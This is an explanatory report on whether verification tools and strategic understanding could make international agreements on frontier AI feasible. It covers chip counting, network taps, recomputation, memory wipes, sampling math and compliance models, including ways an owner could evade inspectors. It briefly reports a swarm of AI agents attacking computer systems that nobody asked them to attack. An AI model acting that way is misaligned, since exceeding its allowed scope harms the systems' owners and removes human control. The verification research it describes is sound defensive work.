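# Whether Technical Progress and Strategic Understanding Make Cooperation on Advanced AI More Feasible

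## What the claim says and what it assumes

The countries and companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) share some of its dangers. If a terrorist uses a poorly secured AI model to build a weapon, or a developer loses control of its model, people may suffer in countries that had no part in making it. Some researchers, officials and AI developers argue that rivals will find it easier to cooperate against such dangers as they get better tools for checking what each side does with AI and learn more about each other and the risks they share.

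The claim combines two causal arguments. The verification argument is that parties that distrust each other will accept more demanding agreements once each can confirm that the other keeps them. The understanding argument is that parties will want such agreements more than they do now if they have an accurate picture of the shared risks and of their rivals' capabilities, aims and fears. A government might meet one condition without the other, for example by badly wanting a treaty it has no means of policing, or by having excellent monitoring and still preferring to race.

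### Frontier AI, compute and verification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it in much the same way. An agreement on frontier AI must therefore either update its threshold as systems improve or keep a fixed one that will eventually cover ordinary systems.

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, or the chips themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a use of compute "large-scale" if it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and they limit their proposals to such uses. This keeps inspectors out of small laboratories and home computers, but they acknowledge that it also leaves small-scale uses of a dangerous model largely unmonitored.

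Verification is the set of processes and tools that one party uses to confirm that another is keeping agreed rules. Some methods, such as satellite photography and spying, don't need the inspected party's permission, while others need its help. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI governance researchers, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that the methods used without permission are not enough to verify an agreement on AI. These methods can show roughly how many data centers and power lines a country is building, but they can't reliably show what computations the data centers are running. Verification also doesn't include enforcement, so someone still has to respond to any violation found.

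Most proposals start by counting chips. Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can copy the first two onto a drive, but chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier AI cannot do without them, since the compute used to train it roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can find the data centers that hold large collections of chips, and inspectors can measure their capacity. Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike ideas that are already published. The supply also depends on few organisations, since TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

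A finite stock of chips also helps with the harder problem of unreported activity. Suppose a country owns a million AI chips and inspectors have accounted for the work of 980,000. A forbidden project must run on the other 20,000, or on chips the inspectors do not know about. Harack and colleagues point out that each additional chip whose use is known reduces the possible size of a hidden violation.

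All this depends on the significant assumption that the most capable systems will continue to need a great deal of compute. Harack and colleagues try to guard against its failure by supposing that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can spread one training run over many smaller data centers at little cost. Under those conditions, checks must reach small sites as well as large ones.

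### The verification argument

Even a party that fears AI faces pressure not to slow down alone. Baker and colleagues give an example. Suppose that a certain kind of AI system, if developed insecurely, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that took care with its own system would weaken its AI industry and gain little safety, because it would still face the same hazard from everyone else's systems. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described the same pressure on both companies and countries.

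The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Two players would both rather cooperate than both cheat, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat. If they expect to meet repeatedly, cooperation can survive, provided that each can detect and punish the other's cheating. Harack and colleagues build their case on this condition, which verification helps meet by letting each side detect cheating.

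In the simplest terms, a party tempted to cheat compares what it would gain, G, with the chance of discovery, p, multiplied by the penalty that would follow, L. It keeps the agreement if pL is greater than G. Better verification raises p but does not change G or L, and L is zero if nobody is willing to punish cheating. The inability to lower G matters more for AI than for most subjects of treaties, because a government that expects the winner of the race to gain a permanent military advantage will put G very high, so even a good chance of discovery may not deter it.

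Some things take more work to verify than others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a parent needs no special tools to check a child's tooth-brushing, whereas information about the conduct of a nuclear-armed state is incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Harack puts AI closer to the nuclear example.

Better tools lead to better agreements only under several conditions. The obstacle must be mistrust rather than a desire to win. The inspected party must be able to tolerate what inspectors learn, because the information that proves compliance can also expose secrets. The rule must also address the real danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set threshold on a risk test, and the model could still be dangerous.

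### The understanding argument

Strategic understanding has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is knowledge of the shared danger. Baker and colleagues write that experts in 2025 still debated whether AI poses a risk on a par with nuclear war, but that a consensus that it does might form after an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or a clear experimental result. They argue that shocks of that size can lead even geopolitical rivals to cooperate quickly.

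Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is an example of such a change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This is some evidence for the argument, though Amodei had warned about AI risk for years and was easier to persuade than most. He also wants the slowdown to preserve the United States' lead, so seeing a shared danger more clearly does not necessarily weaken the wish to stay ahead.

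The other part is knowledge of the rival. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They meant this as a reason for the United States to talk, but it could also lead a Chinese negotiator to say less.

Accurate knowledge can lead a government to race rather than show restraint. It may learn that its rival is far behind and conclude that it can win, or learn that the rival is about to overtake it and speed up. The argument therefore also assumes that what the parties discover will, on the whole, make racing look worse.

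Each argument depends on the other. Harack and colleagues write that without political will to install the tools, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable", so somebody must want an agreement before the tools to check it exist at scale. Conversely, the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to give governments a common, trusted source of information about what AI systems can do. Technical progress and strategic understanding could therefore reinforce each other, but both could also stall if governments wait for tools that no one will pay for until governments ask for them.

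### Three levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" may mean anything from a phone call to a cap on a rival's most valuable industry, so it helps to separate three levels, ordered by how much they demand.

The lowest level consists of talks and incident warnings. The United States and China agreed on both in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Talks need almost no verification, because a party risks little by attending a meeting and can stop at any time. Harack and colleagues consider the sharing of knowledge about AI risks already verifiable, if the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse. However, the receiver cannot easily check that the information is complete, so it will not know if the sender fails to send a warning.

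At the middle level, the parties adopt shared safety standards and tests. For instance, they might agree that no developer will release a frontier model widely before testing how far it would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. Each side then needs to know that the other ran the test honestly and that the model it tested is the one in use. Harack judges that privacy-protecting features in existing chips are good enough to begin such checks on commercial models, though not to protect state secrets from a great power. However, a developer could still test its public model faithfully and keep a stronger, untested one for its own use.

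The highest level is verified limits on development itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would hold back AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely. They concede that its verification might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Each side would have to confirm that the other is not running forbidden training in any data center, declared or hidden. That can require a great deal of evidence, because it is usually easier to show that something exists than that it does not.

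| Level | What each party must be able to confirm | How far it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident warnings | That what it hears is genuine | Largely possible now; omissions are hard to catch |
| Shared standards and tests | That the other side tested the models it actually uses, and tested them honestly | Partly possible now for commercial models; hidden models are the gap |
| Checked limits on development | That no forbidden work is under way, at known or unknown sites | Not possible now; Harack and colleagues expect it within five years of serious effort for work in data centers |

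The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. A telephone line for reporting AI accidents belongs to the lowest level, but automatic detection of emergencies inside each other's data centers looks harder to check than a limit on training there. Harack and colleagues rate such detection as unverifiable today and answer only "maybe" on whether it will be verifiable in five years. They are more pessimistic about rules for AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

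The scale ranks promises, regardless of who makes them. Amodei also proposes three steps, but orders them mainly by who takes part: first single companies that admit outside evaluators, then companies across the democracies, then governments worldwide. Two companies could reach verified limits while their governments were still only talking.

### Three senses of "feasible"

Much of the disagreement over the claim comes from three meanings of "feasible". An agreement is technically feasible if someone can build checks that would catch a serious violation. It is politically feasible if the governments or companies concerned would sign it, pay for it and admit inspectors. It is stable if they would still comply years later, after chips, algorithms, leaders and the balance of power have changed.

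Experts disagree widely even on technical feasibility. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for checks relying on special hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Oxford researchers are among the more hopeful, but their claims are mostly technical, and they state that success depends on political will. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they warn that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested.

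The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *AI 2040*. Its Plan A is an imagined deal in which the United States and China slow AI development under mutual inspection. The group recommends the deal rather than predicting it, and thinks China could plausibly accept. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal is meant to be "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Alexander does not expect the deal to last indefinitely. Arms control agreements tend to break down, so he thinks the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. Better chips and algorithms set a looser limit of a few decades, because by then dangerous AI may need only the sort of hardware a university owns, which anyone could hide.

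In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman calls trustless verification a category error. Monitoring can help show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leadership and relative power shift. The parties would also still have to trust inspectors, monitoring devices and whoever settles disputes. This seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the Oxford report than to Plan A, because Friedman mostly disputes political feasibility and stability, neither of which Harack and colleagues promise.

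*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how to make compute visible but giving no procedure for making decisions, which leaves it half a deal. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that chips are the right thing to control, since researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest machines. Another replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. The first commenter objected that the plan would still let researchers share their discoveries freely.

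One can also support developing verification tools without accepting the whole claim. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that government and industry develop verification technology together and arrange for a fully verifiable data center to be built. It also recommends extending the American lead in AI.

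## How the use of AI chips can be checked, and how ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking large-scale AI work into two tasks. Inspectors must check whether the owner of a data center has truthfully declared what its chips have been doing, and whether the owner or anyone else is doing work that nobody declared.

To check a declaration, inspectors first confirm that the chips' owner produced its models and outputs in the way it describes. They then test whether those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test of weapons knowledge. To look for undeclared use, they confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centers could have done, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. An owner can declare work without disclosing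 it by handing over a digital fingerprint of its records and keeping the records themselves.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues drew on the research literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. They think any one layer could verify an agreement on its own if states developed it fully, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

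Security features inside the AI chips are the layer closest to the computation. Some are already common because they also protect customers from hackers. For example, some chips will not start if someone has altered their software, and some can certify which program they are running. With further work, chips might also log their activity for later analysis. These logs could be the most precise evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chips. China would be relying on hardware designed by American companies, and the United States would be relying on hardware that had been in Chinese buildings for years. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack secure features.

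*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises the field to put very little effort into making complex chips that both sides can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Saboteurs can also tamper with a chip during manufacture in ways that are very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

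Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, avoid some of this difficulty. Owners can add them to existing data centers, and engineers can design them purely for security, whereas AI chips are designed mostly for speed. The strongest versions would still need new hardware right beside the chips, and both sides would have to vet the devices.

A third layer uses analog sensors such as power meters. Inspectors estimate how much computing a building has done from its electricity use, then check whether the declared work adds up to that total. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the electricity, they ask about the rest. They also rerun parts of the declared work on machines they trust, because otherwise an owner could fill the gap with invented work. Like taps, sensors work with existing chips. However, researchers have not worked out how to estimate computation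 from power accurately enough, or how to detect all fake work.

The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower program gives employees a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so. It is simple and has precedents, but its value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Inspectors can interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but this fails if those involved in a violation lie convincingly. National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but a third country may be unable to check an agency's reports, and spying can damage relations between the parties.

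Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real gain from combining methods is probably smaller, because one problem can weaken several methods. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the machines that rerun declared work would weaken both taps and sensors.

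### One claim from start to finish

Suppose an agreement lets companies keep selling their existing models but forbids them to train stronger ones. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference, which is using a finished model to answer requests, does not change them. A data center's owner claims that one of its clusters "only served an approved model and trained nothing". Cankaya's design would test this claim as follows.

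1. A user's request enters a group of a few hundred chips along a cable with a tap on it, and the model's answer leaves by the same cable. The tap converts each batch of passing data into a hash. This is a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the data changes, and nobody can work backward from it to the data.
2. The fingerprints go to the inspectors and the owner at the same time. The owner computes its own fingerprints from its copy of the data, to make sure that the tap is sending out nothing else.
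3. The owner stores the plain data with a log of what each stretch of it was, for instance the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own building. It fails the check outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the fingerprints.
5. At least three sets of machines repeat the work separately. The owner trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set runs the model that the log names on the same request and compares the result with the recorded answer. This step is recomputation. The machines also check that the model is on the approved list and that the work was inference.
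6. If the machines agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The machines in step 5 must be both fast and trustworthy, and hardly any are. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer that one side trusts to hand the heavy work to ordinary AI chips. The trusted computer gives those chips the request but not the answer that the owner claims to have sent, so a tampered chip can't return the expected answer without doing the work.

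This procedure detects training only indirectly. It requires the owner to account for all data leaving the cluster as the output of approved work, and a secretly trained model is of little use if neither the model nor its answers can get out. Inspectors can also tap the cables between chips, since training normally sends far more data along them than inference does. They can require the owner to erase the machines' memory periodically, so that progress on an unfinished training run cannot accumulate there.

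A simpler system might measure only how much of a cluster's computing went to training. Cankaya thinks inspectors would learn too little from such totals, and so wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. Cankaya considers running an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud, the hardest violation to catch, because the computation looks normal. A system that could catch this would also catch secret training.

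Because the owner keeps its records, inspectors can recheck them later with better software, so an owner who evades today's checks would also have to evade future ones. All of this assumes that guards or cameras watch the equipment continuously, because otherwise someone could run a second cable around the tap.

### How many samples are enough

Recomputing everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would recompute a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors pick n records at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and all n picks miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

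1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false and the inspectors check 300, the chance that they miss every false record is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so they catch the owner about 95% of the time. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

A cheat who needs fewer false records is harder to catch. If only 0.1% of records are false, 300 samples have a 26% chance of including one, and inspectors need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of records that are false. An owner who hid 1,000 false records among ten million would have a 97% chance of getting past 300 samples, but only about a 5% chance of getting past 30,000, or 0.3% of the total. The right sample size depends on the smallest violation that matters. Cankaya lists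 this as an open question, asking how many secret training runs, and of what size, would defeat a treaty meant to slow AI down.

Repeated checks also make cheating easier to catch. *Fides*, an open-source software simulation of the kind of tap that Plan A calls for, includes a device that secretly runs one training step in each period of otherwise honest work. In its model, inspectors have about a 46% chance of catching the device in any one period and a more than 99.7% chance over ten periods. The simulation uses artificial records, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic rather than the performance of a real tap.

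The formula assumes that the owner commits to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will pick, that the records cover everything the cluster did, and that recomputing a false record always exposes it. If recomputing exposed a false record only half the time, the 95% in the first example would fall to 78%.

Honest records must never fail the check, either. If one honest record in a thousand failed by accident, a check of 300 records would raise a false alarm about a quarter of the time. Cankaya expects a full system to check millions of pieces of work a day, which would produce thousands of false alarms daily at that error rate. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated each alarm as cheating, but if they dismissed the alarms as malfunctions, a real cheat could use the same excuse.

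### Why honest recomputations used to disagree

The way AI chips do arithmetic was one such source of false alarms for recomputation. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

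An AI chip splits a long sum into pieces, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can change the result, so two runs of the same model on the same request could differ slightly even when nobody was cheating. Inspectors therefore had to accept near matches, which made cheating harder to detect because a small discrepancy could come from either ordinary rounding or hidden work.

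One solution is to rewrite the software so that it always adds numbers in the same order. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced the work a chip could do by about 20%, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported very little loss from its own version.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) left the software unchanged and recorded the conditions of each run. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model among chips and number of simultaneous requests. Runs on different cards of the same type, rented from different companies, also matched. Of these conditions, only the number of simultaneous requests changes much while a model is in service, so the owner would have to log one additional whole number each time the model runs.

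Inspectors do not need the same chips as the owner. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round their sums, and it predicted their results exactly. Most tests covered single parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but Cankaya also checked a full run through all 36 blocks. Exact matching failed for some compressed models, whose software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya traced the fault in one of these models and fixed it by using a different routine for the same calculation.

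This result makes the comparison a matter of pass or fail for the setups that Cankaya tested. The pattern of rounding, which would otherwise be noise, also shows which chips and software the owner used. Hardware faults could still cause a mismatch even if the owner is honest. The experiments covered only inference on NVIDIA chips with two widely used software packages, so they do not settle whether exact matching will work for training, other makers' chips or the private software of frontier developers.

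### What inspectors could use today

Inspectors could start by talking to people and reviewing records. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Inspectors can also visit data centers and count the chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates in its Plan A that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead to others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that about 99% of AI computing takes place in large data centers that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Both figures come from the same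 group, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

If the world had ten million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to fill a very large data center. A hidden building full of advanced chips is a more serious threat than thousands of linked home computers, because the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

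Inspectors could also make training harder without monitoring the computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* builds on the fact that chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. Owners could remove the fast cables between groups of chips, or install devices that limit how much data each group can send. According to the article, governments could do either securely with one year's notice, with a limit as low as 100 kilobits per second. Inspectors can confirm that a cable is missing by looking, which avoids much of the trust problem. These limits would slow training but not prevent it, and they would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with little communication between chips.

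### Tools in testing

Network taps are among the most mature of the new tools, because other industries already use similar devices. The German stock exchange has installed 60 to record its traffic, partly because financial regulators require exact evidence of when trades took place. In April 2026, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimated what such devices would cost in an AI data center.

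| Where the tap sits | What it captures | Cost as a share of the data center | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Requests, answers, and files going in or out | Under 0.01% | Can capture everything with parts already on sale |
| Cables to storage | Which models and data the chips load and save | About 0.3–0.5% | Can probably fingerprint everything |
| Optical cables between chips | Intermediate results of training and inference | About 0.2–1.5% | Random samples only |

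The edge figure comes from Cankaya's example of a data center with 200,000 chips, which allows for a hundred times as much traffic as the models' answers alone should produce. Handling that traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of this type, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01%. The estimate covers only materials, not installation, guards or the machines for recomputation.

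Taps inside the building cost more because the traffic there is much faster. Some of that traffic runs over short copper cables within a rack, which inspectors can't tap without the manufacturer's help. Cankaya expects tapping these cables to be costly and to take at least a year to prepare. As manufacturers connect more chips with copper, optical taps will miss more of the work.

Unlike a stock exchange, which can trust its own recording equipment, rival governments would each suspect the other of tampering with a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a tap in which processors from the two sides check each other, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. It estimates that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

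Nobody yet knows how much information could slip past a tap at the edge of a real data center. Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps alone are enough, and offers a rough, untested estimate of 100 bits per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 2,500 years to leak out. But about a megabyte of text could leak out every day, so a limit that protects against theft of a whole model may not prevent someone from using the model secretly.

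The first pilots combine network taps with other tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design says it is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It is using DiFR, a comparison method that tolerates small numerical differences instead of requiring an exact match. Amodo also has projects on power analysis and tap design.

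Another of its projects is a way to check that memory has been wiped. Inspectors send the owner a short seed, from which its machines generate enough random-looking numbers to fill all their memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. An owner that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves no space for anything else.

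Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the first tests of the method. In one, it erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Scaling up from tests on larger hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without the disks and over 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage. The second estimate is so much longer because Amodo's test drive, though rated to write 4,000 megabytes per second, averaged about 160 when the team filled it completely. Writing to several disks at once might shorten the wipe.

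Amodo expects that less than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) will be impossible to erase. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says that a wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to reliably destroy a partly trained model, and expresses doubt that this is achievable. One gibibyte is about 0.007% of 15 terabytes, so Amodo would narrowly meet that threshold if it met its target. Leaving out the disks would make the wipe much faster, but the same leftover would then be a larger share of the memory. Amodo also has not yet found a way to wipe the memory inside network switches.

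Lucid Computing, a startup, is putting more emphasis on testing its verification system against attackers. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute supplies a red team of experts who try to defeat the system without showing Lucid their plans in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the red team succeeds.

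Lucid also aims for its system to estimate computing from electricity use to within 10%, and to detect any unauthorized move of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level. An error of 10% is good for a first attempt, but in a data center with 100,000 chips it could hide the work of 10,000, so power readings would need support from other evidence. The design also relies partly on security features inside the chips, which Cankaya would not trust between rival governments. Lucid says that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem and that its system is not ready to police a treaty.

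### What exists only on paper

Developers have made far more progress on the separate tools than on joining them into a system that can withstand attack. Amodo has graded the 17 pieces of engineering needed for Plan A's approach to taps and recomputation. Lucid reports that the grades show significant progress on algorithms. The security of the recomputation machines, the reporting of results, the checks that taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits are "not on track". Attack tests on recomputation have not started.

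*Fides* lists the grades as four pieces of work active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count must be wrong. The general picture is less doubtful. Friedman reads Plan A's own assessment in much the same way, and adds large-scale monitoring and protection against hidden leaks to the work that is either not started or not on track. Lucid wants to fill these gaps, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, while Friedman mentions them to criticize the plan.

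The isolated room in Cankaya's example is also still a design, and nobody has built the full arrangement of three sets of machines that check each other before releasing a verdict. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing it, might one day replace the room, but Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature. Engineers have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it ran on a programmable commercial switch. A treaty would probably require simpler, purpose-built circuits that are harder to tamper with, and nobody has made those.

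The design leaves some practical questions open, including how to install and power the taps securely. The parties would also need to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a failed check was a fault or a violation, perhaps with the owner disclosing more at each stage. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

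Trustworthy chips are even further off. Baker and colleagues call for open designs that outside experts have thoroughly vetted, and ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Manufacturers would then have to adopt the designs in their leading products. Cankaya notes that AI hardware has a lead time of years, which is one reason to prefer equipment that owners can add to the chips they already have.

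### Published estimates of time and cost

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a slightly more optimistic estimate for one component, recomputation, which it says governments could "probably" have securely in place with a year's notice. It expresses less confidence that they could keep hidden signals below 1% of traffic, and says memory wipes might be impractical on that schedule. Cankaya wants a system that owners could install within weeks or months of a decision, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast.

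Judging by the pilots, one to two years seems optimistic. Lucid has allowed 18 months to build and attack a system for 16 chips, and a treaty would have to cover millions. A government that treated this as urgent could spend far more than a startup and run many projects at once, so Lucid's schedule is not a minimum. But money can't entirely replace the cycle of attack and repair, because engineers can fix a weakness only after someone finds it. The five years that Harack and colleagues allow for data centers seem easier to defend.

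Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. For a building that costs as much as Colossus 1, that would be $9 million to $93 million, or roughly 10 to 100 times Cankaya's estimate for taps at the edge. This would leave money for other equipment, although taps on the cables between chips could use up the whole amount if they cost as much as the upper end of Cankaya's range. Cankaya aims to keep the total below 10% of the cost of the hardware under inspection, and ideally below 1%.

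Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Cankaya says there are too few staff and too little agreement about what to build, and has appealed for engineers with experience in networks, hardware and security. Baker and colleagues also want more funding for research, pilot programs with companies and organized attempts to break the designs.

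## How soon cheating must be caught, and how AI progress changes that

Comparing the gain from cheating with the expected penalty ignores how long the cheating goes undetected. A government that knew inspectors would eventually catch it might still cheat if it could collect the gains for several years first. An agreement therefore has to keep the detection delay (the time between the start of a violation and its discovery) short.

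### The compliance condition

The repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma brings in time, because each party decides again in every period whether to comply. The calculation needs five quantities:

- c is a party's payoff in each period when both sides comply.
- t is its payoff in each period when it cheats undetected and the other side complies.
- n is its payoff in each period after the deal has collapsed and both sides race.
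- δ (delta) is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 today.
- k is the detection delay, counted in periods.

Cheating tempts and collapse hurts, so t is greater than c, and c is greater than n.

A party that always complies gets c now, δc in the next period, δ²c in the one after, and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A cheat gets t for k periods and n from then on, which adds up to [t(1 − δ^k) + δ^k·n]/(1 − δ). Both totals have the same divisor, so complying pays at least as well as cheating if

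c ≥ t(1 − δ^k) + δ^k·n.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of t and n. A longer delay puts more weight on t, the payoff from undetected cheating.

If c = 3, t = 5, n = 1 and δ = 0.9, the deal survives a delay of six periods but not seven. With six, δ^k is 0.531 and cheating is worth 2.87 per period, slightly less than the 3 from complying. With seven, δ^k is 0.478 and cheating is worth 3.09.

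Real inspectors can't promise to catch cheating in exactly six periods. If they have the same chance of catching it in every period, then with payoffs unchanged, that chance must be at least one in nine. Inspectors can raise that chance by checking more records.

### When AI progress speeds up

A period in the model can be any length. A cheat in an AI race wants to get ahead, so a natural unit is the time frontier AI takes to advance by some set amount. If each such advance takes two months, a detection delay of one year is six periods, and the deal in the example survives.

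If progress doubles in speed, each step takes one month, so the same year counts as twelve periods. Cheating is then worth 3.87 per period and the deal fails, even though the inspectors are as good as before. To save the deal, they would have to catch cheating within six months.

This assumes that δ applies to steps of progress. A government that discounts by calendar time would put more weight on the next period if periods were shorter, which would offset the effect of shortening them. But faster progress would probably also raise what cheating yields each month. If periods stay at two months and the cheat's extra gain doubles, so that t rises from 5 to 7, the deal survives if detection takes three periods but fails if it takes four, so inspectors again have six months to catch cheating.

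Much of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes on 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at about 196 days, or six and a half months. During a year's delay in detecting cheating, the time horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the slower pace and tenfold at the newer one.

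The two figures don't prove that progress has accelerated recently, because METR's estimate for models since 2024 alone was already 89 days. More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

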